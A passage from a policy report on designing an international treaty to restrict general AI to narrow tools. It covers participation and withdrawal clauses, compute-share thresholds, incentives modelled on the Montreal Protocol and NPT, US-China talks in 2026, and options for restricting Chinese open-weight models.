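Scher and colleagues instead try to make leaving unattractive. Under their proposal, a state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. They also mention stronger options. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, chips could need regular licences from several governments, or states could put important data centres in third countries that would be able to seize them. If these measures worked, a state that left would have no means to race, and the others would not need to threaten to resume. But they acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from leaving the NPT and building nuclear weapons. A government determined to leave could refuse to surrender its chips, so the reliability of the notice period depends on the controls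 already in the hardware.

### What existing AI agreements and drafts provide

The Council of Europe's AI convention commits its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not cap general AI. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, it takes effect roughly three months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026.

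In October 2026, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, still listed that as the only ratification among 21 signatories. The United States had signed but not ratified, and China had not signed. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino could bring the convention into force by ratifying it. Even with this low threshold, the convention was not yet in force more than two years after it opened for signature.

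China has led the creation of a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. They included Russia and Brazil but no member of the G7 or the EU, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* points out. The Russian site Клерк.ру reports that the number of signatories later rose to 38 and that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026. But it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so the organisation may not have formally begun work.

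This agreement also aims at cooperation rather than restriction, but its membership is useful for testing a clause that only counts states. Its 38 signatories could satisfy a clause requiring 30 states without the United States, and NATO's 32 members could satisfy it without China.

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, comes much closer to a tool-only regime. Its commentary says that no agreement would be viable without both the United States and China, but its closing articles on revision, withdrawal and duration do not make ratification by both countries a condition of entry into force. Several of its deadlines run from entry into force, including the 120 days each party has to locate its large chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. Without a participation clause, a state that ratified early could not tell whether it had to begin before its main rival had accepted the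 same duty.

Once the agreement is running, the United States and China can amend it by consensus on the Executive Council, and other parties can only recommend amendments. A state such as South Korea might therefore lose most of its influence once it ratifies. If the clause made such a state's ratification necessary, the state would probably demand a seat on the Executive Council before ratifying.

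Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed. That group would include the United States, France and the Netherlands, but not South Korea or Taiwan, so it would lack two important parts of the chip supply chain. He presents this as a pessimistic case and expects the signatories to press others to join.

Belfield proposes a condition for each state instead of one for the whole group. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only after an international agency had certified its domestic regulation. Each importing state would get chips when it qualified, however many others took part. The exporting states would still have to agree before the scheme could start, so they would need a clause of their own.

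### Shares of compute

The Montreal formula could bring an AI treaty into force without China, though it looks suitable because a few states have most of the compute. The United States accounts for about 72% of new compute since 2022, so it could meet a two-thirds threshold alone. Adding a minimum of 11 states would hardly help, because the other ten could be states without a single large data centre. China, with about 10%, could then continue to train and publish general models.

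If a share clause requires a share of T, a state can block it alone when its own share is greater than 1 − T, the most that the clause allows to remain outside. China's 10% would give it a veto only if T were above 90%. The table applies this to several possible clauses, using the same shares and leaving 18% for all other states.

| Condition | Could it start without China? | Who could block it alone |
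|---|---|---|
| 30 ratifications | Yes | Nobody |
| Two-thirds of compute | Yes, with the United States alone | The United States |
| Two-thirds of compute and 11 states | Yes, with the United States and any ten others | The United States |
| 91% of compute | No | The United States, China and any other state with more than 9% |
| The United States and China by name | No | The United States and China |
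| Both by name, plus inspections at listed chip factories | No | The United States, China and the authorities that control the factories |

The 91% clause requires China to join, but only by one percentage point. If China's share fell to 8%, the remaining states would have 92% and could start without it. Raising the threshold to 95% would leave more room for error, but any group of states with more than 5% of compute could then block the regime. Such a group could demand concessions even if it had no leading AI developer.

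High shares have also been hard to reach. To enter into force, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 needed acceptance by governments that accounted for 85% of the trade of all those listed in an annex. It never met that condition, and governments applied it provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s.

Provisional application might let an AI regime start before all the required states had joined, but it would be a weak basis for compute limits. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can normally end its provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to join. Members could therefore lose the protection of a long withdrawal period just when a rival was preparing a large training run.

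The negotiators would also have to agree on the figures. The Montreal and Kyoto negotiators fixed a base year, and Kyoto's conference report included a table of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions so that nobody could later dispute how much each country's ratification counted. An AI treaty could have a similar table, but negotiators would have to settle whether the chips that Oracle runs in Malaysia for ByteDance count as American, Malaysian or Chinese. The table would also go out of date quickly. If the world's stock of compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the base-year stock would be only about 6% of the total after three years.

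### Naming the states that matter

Naming the United States and China avoids the arithmetic and makes the clause easy to check. It also means that neither has to restrict its developers until the other has ratified. But domestic opponents in either country could then keep the regime from taking effect anywhere. If the US government submitted it as a treaty, 34 of the 100 senators could block ratification. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and that treaty, which requires US ratification, has still not entered into force.

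A state should be on the list only if the others would prefer not to begin without it. Otherwise the clause gives that state an unwanted veto, and the others' threat to wait for it is as weak as the nine states' threat to stop in Barrett's example. Under the limits now being discussed, the United States and China both belong on the list, but a small country with no advanced chips or factories does not, even if the others would welcome it as a member.

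The case for including the main chip suppliers is stronger than the case for including most users of AI. If South Korea stayed out, its companies could supply memory to projects outside the agreement, and Samsung can also manufacture advanced processors. A clause about lithography should name the Netherlands, not only the EU, because the Dutch government issues the export licences. The EU would probably have to ratify as well, since the agreement would overlap with its own AI law.

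The clause cannot simply list Taiwan as a state, because China would refuse to sign. Scher and colleagues suggest following the practice under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a trilateral agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The convention that manages tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific is another model. It lets a "fishing entity" accept its rules in writing without becoming a state party, and Taiwan takes part on that basis. An AI treaty could list chip factories instead of governments and take effect only once inspections were working at each one. That would keep the treaty from starting without the world's most important chip factories, and Beijing would not have to recognise Taiwan as a state.

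Each addition makes the start less likely, however. Suppose that the clause depends on the United States, China, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan, and that each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing. The chance that all five agree is only 33%. The regime could lose less time by attaching different conditions to different duties:

1. Duties to declare large data centres and admit inspectors begin when the United States and China have both ratified.
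2. A high training cap begins when inspections are also working at every factory on an annexed list.
3. A lower cap replaces it when every state on a second list, chosen for its independent developers, has ratified.
4. If the United States or China gives notice of withdrawal, the other may suspend its own limits from the day the withdrawal takes effect.

The first step resembles a path that Scher and colleagues outline, in which the two powers exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems and data centres before accepting stricter limits. The exchange would give each government some evidence of the other's honesty before either stopped any training. The information could also help negotiators draw up the lists for the later stages.

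A regime could avoid giving France a veto by starting at the higher of the two caps, Aguirre's 10²⁷ FLOP, and lowering it when France joined. Mistral could complete a 10²⁶-FLOP training run within months on its present chips, but would need more than two years to reach 10²⁷. Members that consider models below 10²⁷ FLOP dangerous would object that the first stage still allows such models. They would have to choose between that risk and the risk that France delays the whole regime.

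The negotiators should use estimates of the chips available to outside projects to choose the second list, but the clause itself should only name states, because everyone can see whether a named state has ratified. A condition such as "no outside project has more than 26,000 H100-equivalents" could not be verified with confidence while estimates of smuggled chips differ by more than a million H100-equivalents. It would describe the members' real concern more closely than a list of states does, but a government that regretted ratifying could keep disputing the figures and prevent the limits from starting.

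Barrett's credibility objection matters most for the fourth provision, which lets one of the two powers suspend its limits if the other leaves but does not oblige it to. Suspension is optional because ending the limits automatically would force both into a race even if they could still contain the damage. The drawback is that a state thinking of leaving may hope the other will keep to its limits alone. Extending the same right to every member would make this worse, because if one minor state left, all the others would have a legal excuse to resume.

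A deadline can keep one missing state from blocking a treaty forever. The Pacific tuna convention required ratification by three states north of the 20th parallel and seven south of it. If three northern states had not ratified within three years, any 13 ratifications would be enough. Too few northern states ratified in time, so the convention took effect in 2004 under the second rule. A similar deadline might suit the inspection duties of an AI regime, or limits meant only to make general agents rarer in commerce. But if the deadline applied to the training caps, China could avoid them by waiting until it passed, and the United States would then have to stop while its strongest rival continued.

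## Bringing reluctant states in

A participation clause can keep an agreement from taking effect until certain states ratify it, but it gives those states little reason to ratify. Earlier agreements persuaded hesitant governments by restricting their trade, paying their costs or offering them technology. All three methods are harder to use for AI while China publishes general models, because states outside the agreement already get for free much of what members could offer.

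### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban and fund

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members in both directions. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the first group of controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those. A country that stayed out therefore lost suppliers and customers. Brack writes that the negotiators later disagreed about whether it had mattered more to get more states to join or to stop factories from moving to states that had not.

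The trade ban applied separately to each group of chemicals, so a member that had not accepted the controls on a newly added group counted as an outsider for that group. According to a government note from the Global Atmosphere Division, states had until May 1993 to ratify the 1990 London Amendment or submit data. Members would then stop trading several chemicals with states that had done neither. An AI regime could do the same when it lowered its training cap, so that a state that accepted the old cap but not the new one would keep some benefits of membership and lose others.

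Article 4 also exempted any non-member that followed the rules and reported its data, if a meeting of the members confirmed this. A similar exemption would suit Taiwan, which cannot join as a state. It might suit a French government that was willing to limit training but not to join an agreement run by Washington and Beijing.

Another part of the article would be much harder to copy. It required members to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a controlled solvent. In 1993 they decided that such a ban was not feasible. A ban would be even less feasible for AI, because nobody can reliably tell which model wrote a program or helped to design a machine part. Members could block a foreign chatbot, but foreign companies could still use a forbidden model and export what they made with it.

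Poorer countries also wanted money. They already had ten more years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member state eventually followed. The money probably helped, but the export ban was approaching at the same time, so it is unclear from the dates alone which mattered more.

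The fund could estimate the cost of refitting a refrigerator factory. In a tool-only regime, some costs would be just as easy to estimate, such as training inspectors or moving chips into declared data centres. But the largest loss would be the benefits of general models that nobody has built yet. Governments could only guess at their value, and those asking for compensation would have a reason to guess high.

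### Civil technology in return for restraint

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to civil nuclear technology, and members that can help them develop it promise to do so. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) treats such benefit-sharing as a way to encourage states to take part. Its other example is the chemical weapons inspectorate's support for peaceful chemistry.

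A review of treaty proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), suggests that sharing AI resources could attract states behind the frontier. It adds that leading states might also favor sharing because it could increase their share of the world market. American cloud companies, for example, might welcome new customers for narrow systems if they could no longer sell stronger general ones.

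But technology supplied for peaceful use can help a state build what the treaty forbids. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Shared computing clusters carry a similar risk, since the chips that train a model to read X-rays can also train a general one. But the supplier would have more control over a cluster than Canada had over the reactor, because it could keep the hardware in its own country, monitor each job and cut off a user who broke the rules.

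Offering states technology in return for joining an agreement is also less effective when outsiders can get the same technology. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their rule against trading with states that do not accept full inspections. India could then buy reactors and fuel without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty or giving up its weapons. Chinese open weights similarly give every outsider access to AI from the start, without having to join an agreement.

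### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus studied a broader penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members, regardless of the emissions from producing it. He simulated the choices of 15 regions. Without a tariff, the only stable clubs were those that hardly cut emissions. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in most or all regions. At $100 a tonne, even the highest tariff he tested, 10%, did not bring in every region.

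The same logic gives a rough estimate of the tariff an AI regime would need. Suppose joining would cost a state a share C of its national income, and its exports to members are worth a share E of that income. If its exporters absorbed the whole tariff and sold as much as before, a tariff of C / E would make staying out as expensive as joining.

| Cost of joining, as a share of national income | Tariff needed if exports to members are 20% of income | Tariff needed if they are 5% of income |
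|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 3% | 15% | 60% |

The real tariffs would have to be higher, because exporters could pass on some of the cost or sell elsewhere. The table also shows why a small club would have trouble growing. When few states belong, an outsider sells little to them and can ignore the tariff, but the same tariff affects more of its exports each time an important trading partner joins. A stricter regime would also need a higher tariff. The MIRI limit would end South Korea's frontier programme, so a tariff high enough to make the country accept Aguirre's cap might be too low to make it accept the MIRI limit.

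A general tariff has an advantage over a penalty aimed at AI because members could tax a country's exports of cars and steel, whereas a 10% tariff on its free model downloads would collect nothing.

Nordhaus wanted governments to change international trade law to allow these tariffs and forbid retaliation. No such law exists, and China has shown that it will retaliate. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that China answered American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths. A tariff might persuade a medium-sized exporter to join, but it is unlikely to persuade China.

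### What the MIRI draft offers and threatens

MIRI's plan combines most of these measures. In its post on states outside the agreement, MIRI proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. Wealthier members would also give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs. The United States and China would set up most of the monitoring in the early years, when it is most expensive, so a small country that joined later would pay less. Scher and colleagues also mention security as a possible benefit. They expect a coalition that included both countries to attract nearly all other states.

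Members would ban imports of AI services from states that stayed out and deny those states chips. If this did not work, members could add wider trade restrictions, economic sanctions and visa bans. MIRI justifies the import ban partly as a way to protect members' own companies, which foreign competitors could otherwise undercut by ignoring safety rules. The Montreal negotiators similarly worried that factories would move abroad.

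An import ban would hurt a company that sells access to its model much more than one that publishes weights for fame. Airbnb and DoorDash say they paid Chinese developers nothing, so a ban would not have reduced those developers' sales. The ban would also give some companies abroad little reason to lobby their governments to join. For example, it would hardly affect a Brazilian bank that uses a Chinese model internally and does not export AI services.

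The offer of free time on supervised clusters could be worth more to a poor state than another set of weights it cannot run at scale. Even if the weights are free, running Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter takes the memory of at least 35 H100s, which would cost about $1.1 million at 2025 prices. A ministry could afford one such system, but serving a whole country would take many.

### Why accept narrow tools when general weights are free?

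A government comparing the two offers would probably care about more than cost. If it already worried about foreign suppliers cutting it off, it would notice that the coalition could withdraw computing time but not downloaded weights.

Members could instead publish the weights of their narrow models, so that a country could keep its medical or farming tools even if it fell out with the coalition. But outsiders could then download the same tools without joining, so the tools would no longer be a reason to join. Benefits that members can withdraw give them more bargaining power, but give the joining country little security. One compromise would be to place supervised clusters inside that country and promise long notice before cutting off access. This would reassure its government but also make the chips easier for it to seize.

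The free general models would also keep improving. Suppose supervised compute and narrow tools are worth 100 a year to a country, and the best free general model is worth 60 but gains 30% in value each year (these numbers are invented). The free model would be worth 78 after one year and about 101 after two, so a country that was happy to join would then want to leave. The coalition would have to keep increasing its offer as long as outsiders kept publishing better models.

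Whether reluctant states join depends largely on what the rules would take away from them. Under the MIRI draft, a state that joined would keep the models it already runs. Members could also offer cheap hosted access to existing American general models, which would compete with Chinese open weights much better than a narrow tool would. Aguirre's rules might not allow this.

Some governments may want restrictions for their own protection. After an attack like the one on South Korea's banks, a finance ministry might see free general agents as a threat as well as a benefit. It could then value help with cyber defence more than shared compute. A country that had not experienced such an attack would have less reason to give up free models, and compute and narrow tools alone would probably not persuade it while China kept publishing those models.

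### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is already offering these countries help with AI without requiring them to restrict anything. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as countries of the Global South. They include Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa, Senegal and Pakistan. China plans to provide about 5,000 training opportunities through cooperation centres linked to groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. At WAICO's launch, Xi Jinping promised to help poorer countries gain access to AI.

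WAICO could be compatible with a tool-only regime. Xi also called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency systems to make AI safer, and Chatham House reports that China wants AI to remain under human control. If Beijing joined the regime, it could use WAICO to distribute narrow tools and train inspectors. Malaysia's membership would be especially useful because Chinese developers rent many chips there.

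But Beijing would have to explain to these governments why it had stopped releasing free models. Chatham House observes that limiting foreign downloads would make Chinese models less attractive and could reduce their popularity abroad. China would therefore lose some influence by joining, and it might ask the United States for something in return.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed at their May 2026 summit to begin a dialogue on AI and have been talking since, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Both had rejected the idea of slowing down before the first results appeared.

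On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow development. Two days later, China's foreign ministry answered that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" served nobody's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that the state-backed Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on exports of AI technology to China, so Beijing's answer does not show how it would respond to equal limits on both sides. Still, Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for slower development either.

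The next day the same ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, spoke of strengthening safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control. He said the United Nations should be the main channel for global governance, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). That position is hard to reconcile with the MIRI draft's two-member council, although China might give up the principle in exchange for a veto.

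Before the September summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The summit produced a formal dialogue, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments had not said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He believed the United States was at least a year ahead and did not want to open up its work to China, CBS News reports.

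On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning that their interests would not always coincide.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed not to let AI take major military actions on its own. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement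 after the talks.

Trump went further on 20 November and announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement was a clear change from September, but it is weak evidence that he would accept a cap on training, because VOA also quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

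### From warnings to a restriction

A tool-only regime would need much more than the two governments had announced by late November 2026.

| Subject | Position in late November 2026 | What a tool-only regime would need |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | A channel for warnings, with no public list of what to report | A shared definition, deadlines and a duty to provide evidence |
| Testing | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | Agreed tests that decide which models the rules restrict |
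| Military use | A spoken understanding about major operations | Limits on civilian general AI as well |
| Training and data centres | No announced limits | A compute cap, declared sites and inspectors |
| Open weights | No announced joint rule | A shared rule on which models developers may publish |
| Other states | No announced joint policy | Common benefits and penalties |

The measures in the first two rows could still help. If one government reported a serious failure honestly, the other would have some reason to believe its later reports about data centres. Exchanging test methods could also help them agree on which abilities are dangerous. But two countries can warn each other about accidents for years while both build stronger general models, without having to reveal where their chips are.

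The United States could offer China more chips in return for accepting limits, but it has been tightening access instead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Trump later said he wanted to sell China only older ones and would accept selling none. Such an offer may also be losing value. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of NVIDIA's H200s while they tried to build their own supply. If Chinese chips improve, Beijing will have less reason to accept inspectors in exchange for American chips.

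Each power could still use its own restraint as an incentive for the other. An American halt that China could verify would remove China's risk of falling further behind, and a Chinese halt would protect the lead that Trump says he wants to keep. These benefits don't depend on trade concessions, but they do require inspections that the two governments have not yet said they would accept. American politics could also be an obstacle. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and one analyst it quotes thinks Trump now has less room to deliver what he promised. If the Chinese government doubted that he could deliver, it would have a reason to keep its own laboratories working until Washington had ratified an agreement.

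## Restricting foreign weights inside participating states

While talks with outside states continue, a member can restrict domestic use of the models those states publish. It doesn't need any foreign government's consent to do this, but it can act only against people and companies under its own jurisdiction. The table lists its options from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | What it leaves untouched | Tried against Chinese models? |
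|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies that use the models | The use itself | Under discussion in the United States |
| Procurement ban | Government agencies and their software suppliers | Private use | Yes, against DeepSeek |
| Critical infrastructure ban | Operators of power grids, water systems and similar services | All other companies | Recommended in the United States |
| Duties on cloud and hosting companies | Customers who rent hardware or send requests to a hosted model | Anyone with enough hardware of their own | No, but the US has done this for other technology |
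| Ban on commercial use | All businesses | Private users | Not in the United States |
| Ban on possession | In principle, everyone | Copies that nobody finds | Not in the United States |

Unlike the American measures, which target Chinese models because of their origin, a tool-only regime would restrict models based on what they can do. Its members would therefore have to apply the same rules to Chinese, French, South Korean and American weights.

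### Disclosure

In November 2026, Reuters reported, in a story carried by Hindustan Times, that the US Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies that use Chinese AI models to say so on their websites. According to the report, officials wanted to discourage use of the models without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

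Airbnb, one of the companies the plan would cover, replied that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it uses only a limited number of Chinese ones. A company could probably satisfy a disclosure rule with a similar statement, and customers still wouldn't know how capable the Chinese models are. Just Security argues that labels would be meaningless unless the government also published thorough evaluations. A tool-only regime would benefit more from requiring companies to tell a regulator, in confidence, which base models they use and what each can do without supervision.

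### Bans on government use

On 24 July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. It published the order on 20 October. According to International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), agencies must also remove other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. The order exempts national security systems, which other departments regulate. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), agencies had 60 days from the date of the order to request an exception, and DHS will review the order every year. Private individuals may still download and run the models, according to TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*.

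Most of the department's reasons apply to DeepSeek's hosted service. The company stores data in China, collects personal information when users open accounts and has an iPhone app with serious security flaws. None of this affects an agency that runs the weights on its own servers. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware, but the research it cited was about the app. A tool-only regime would therefore need a different legal basis that let officials exclude a model for being too capable, even if it was secure and sent no data abroad.

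Earlier bans also dealt mainly with the hosted service. In early 2025, Australia banned DeepSeek from federal government devices, Italy's data protection authority blocked its app, and South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. American agencies blocked the service on their networks. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* reports that the Department of Agriculture had recorded only one attempt to reach it by June 2025, and that the Transportation Department initially struggled to block all of its web addresses. Blocking web addresses does not affect a copy of the model already running inside the network.

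A ban on one developer's models also doesn't cover models from other developers. Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Two proposals in Congress would go further than the DHS order. The China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese developers.

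Section 1651 also covers derivatives, which are models made from restricted ones by fine-tuning, distillation, merging or quantization (storing the weights with less precision to save memory), as *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) explains. A tool-only regime would need a similar definition. Otherwise, a supplier could make a small change to a forbidden model and sell it under another name. The ban on distilled models would be the hardest part to enforce, since an inspector with only the finished weights may be unable to tell which model's outputs the developer trained on.

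Procurement bans can also affect private use. A software company that sells one product to both agencies and businesses may drop a restricted model for all customers to avoid maintaining two versions.

### The House committees' twelve recommendations

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published twelve recommendations on 20 November. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees asked, among other things, whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The table draws on summaries by Yeni Şafak and by Smalley (2026), *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, and adds how useful each group of proposals would be to a tool-only regime.

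| Subject | What the committees recommend | Value to a tool-only regime |
|---|---|---|
| American supply | A national initiative to develop open-weight models and promote American AI abroad | Harmful if the models are general |
| Identification | A standard for establishing a model's origin, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in each product | High, especially if the list also records capabilities |
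| Government | A ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work | Moderate, because it depends on origin |
| Critical infrastructure | Removal of Chinese models from sensitive functions, and no federal cybersecurity grants to buy them | Moderate, for the same reason |
| Threats | Systematic testing of foreign models, better intelligence sharing, incident reporting and an independent board to investigate serious cases | High, because this helps even when users ignore a ban |
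| Distillation and data | Tougher action against copying from American models, and scrutiny of training-data sales to Chinese laboratories | Useful for slowing outside developers |
| Allies | Common standards | High, if the standards cover capability |

Congress had not enacted any of these when the committees published them. Yeni Şafak notes that the committees did not show that Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or data leak at Airbnb, DoorDash or Anysphere. Uren finds their account of the risks "a bit handwavy", because they warn of problems that ordinary tests might not detect, and any AI system could have such problems.

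The committees' best argument for acting early is the history of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. A congressional committee warned about its products in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying them because they were cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace Chinese equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee thinks AI models will be harder to remove because they are harder to trace. Once an operator has found a model, though, deleting it costs nothing. Replacing the work it did is expensive, so a ban would be cheapest before operators come to depend on the model.

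### Duties on cloud and hosting companies

A participating state could reach many more users by regulating the companies that run models for others. The largest open models need dozens of expensive chips, which most businesses would rather rent than buy. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American service providers. A rule for those providers would cover Airbnb and their other customers without inspectors having to visit each one.

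The US Commerce Department has a programme for restricting foreign information technology on security grounds. Just Security describes two ways the department could apply it to AI. In 2024 the department banned the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. In 2025 it banned a category of Chinese and Russian technology for internet-connected cars. Similar rules could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs. The car rule is the better precedent for a tool-only regime because it defines a category of technology, but members would still need new legislation to cover weights from friendly countries.

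Providers could instead host only models that have passed a government test. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests testing all models, including American ones, for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and making market access depend on the results. A tool-only regime could add tests of generality and autonomy. Such testing need not cost much. Just Security's earlier article estimates that $60 million a year would let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, regularly evaluate Chinese models and do its other work.

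Companies that host models currently have little duty to examine them. Microsoft states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight models, and leaves the safety assessment to the customer. If tests become mandatory, evaluators can remove an open-weight model's safeguards before testing it, as its users can. This largely answers critics who object that a model may pass with its safeguards in place and become dangerous once someone removes them.

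A member could also order websites such as Hugging Face to take down forbidden weights. That would stop many casual downloads, but users could still download the files from a Chinese site or copy them from someone else.

### Why the Entity List would not stop downloads

American officials have also threatened to put more Chinese AI companies on the Entity List. This would do little to restrict the use of their models in the United States, because the list limits exports to a company but does not forbid Americans from using what the company publishes. Zhipu was already on the list when Hugging Face, an American company, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model to investigate a cyberattack.

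In July Bessent said that new listings and sanctions were "on the table" (Uren, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). By mid-October the US government had not listed any open-weight developers for distilling American models, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. It had earlier delayed blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing (Newsquawk, *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms*, 2026).

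### Bans on commercial use and possession

A ban on commercial use would also bind companies that run models on their own servers. China's treatment of American AI shows how little such a rule can achieve without enforcement. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* reports that China has not approved any American models, but that Chinese researchers and companies use them through foreign proxies with the authorities' tacit consent. The authorities have recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, which may be the start of stricter enforcement. Even so, enforcement is easier for China than it would be for a state restricting open weights, because China can look for traffic to a foreign service, and a company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines produces no such traffic.

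Large companies would probably still obey a commercial ban because they have auditors, and staff who might report them. Fines and lost contracts could also cost them more than a cheap model saves.

The Atlantic Council argues against banning Chinese models outright, saying that governments should regulate conduct instead of code and that a ban could hurt American competition. Punishing misuse afterwards makes sense for fraud or careless handling of data, but it offers much less protection against an irreversible catastrophe, which is the main worry of people who want a tool-only regime.

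Banning possession would extend the rule to private users. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, so they fit on a single hard drive. Police could not search for such copies without very intrusive powers. In the United States, a ban on sharing weights might also violate the First Amendment. Whether the amendment protects weights is an open question, but courts presume that most government bans on publication are unconstitutional. A possession offence might let prosecutors charge someone before an attack, but it would also criminalise many researchers and hobbyists who had done no harm.

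### Replacing general models with narrow tools

People who want to reduce the use of Chinese models usually recommend building American alternatives. Uren thinks that without such alternatives, companies will keep turning to China. The American start-up Reflection AI released one candidate, Beam, in October 2026 for programming and agents. It has 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. If Beam's successors became good enough to replace the best Chinese models, a tool-only regime would have to restrict them too.

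Members would therefore have to meet the demand with tools the regime allows. How well this works depends on the job.

| Job | Possible replacement | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising customer calls | A small model fine-tuned for the task | Little |
| Answering customers | A small model with a fixed set of permitted actions | Help with unusual requests |
| Writing software | A coding assistant whose changes a programmer approves | Long stretches of unsupervised work |
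| Investigating cyberattacks | A capable model that only vetted teams may run, on monitored machines | Some privacy and independence |

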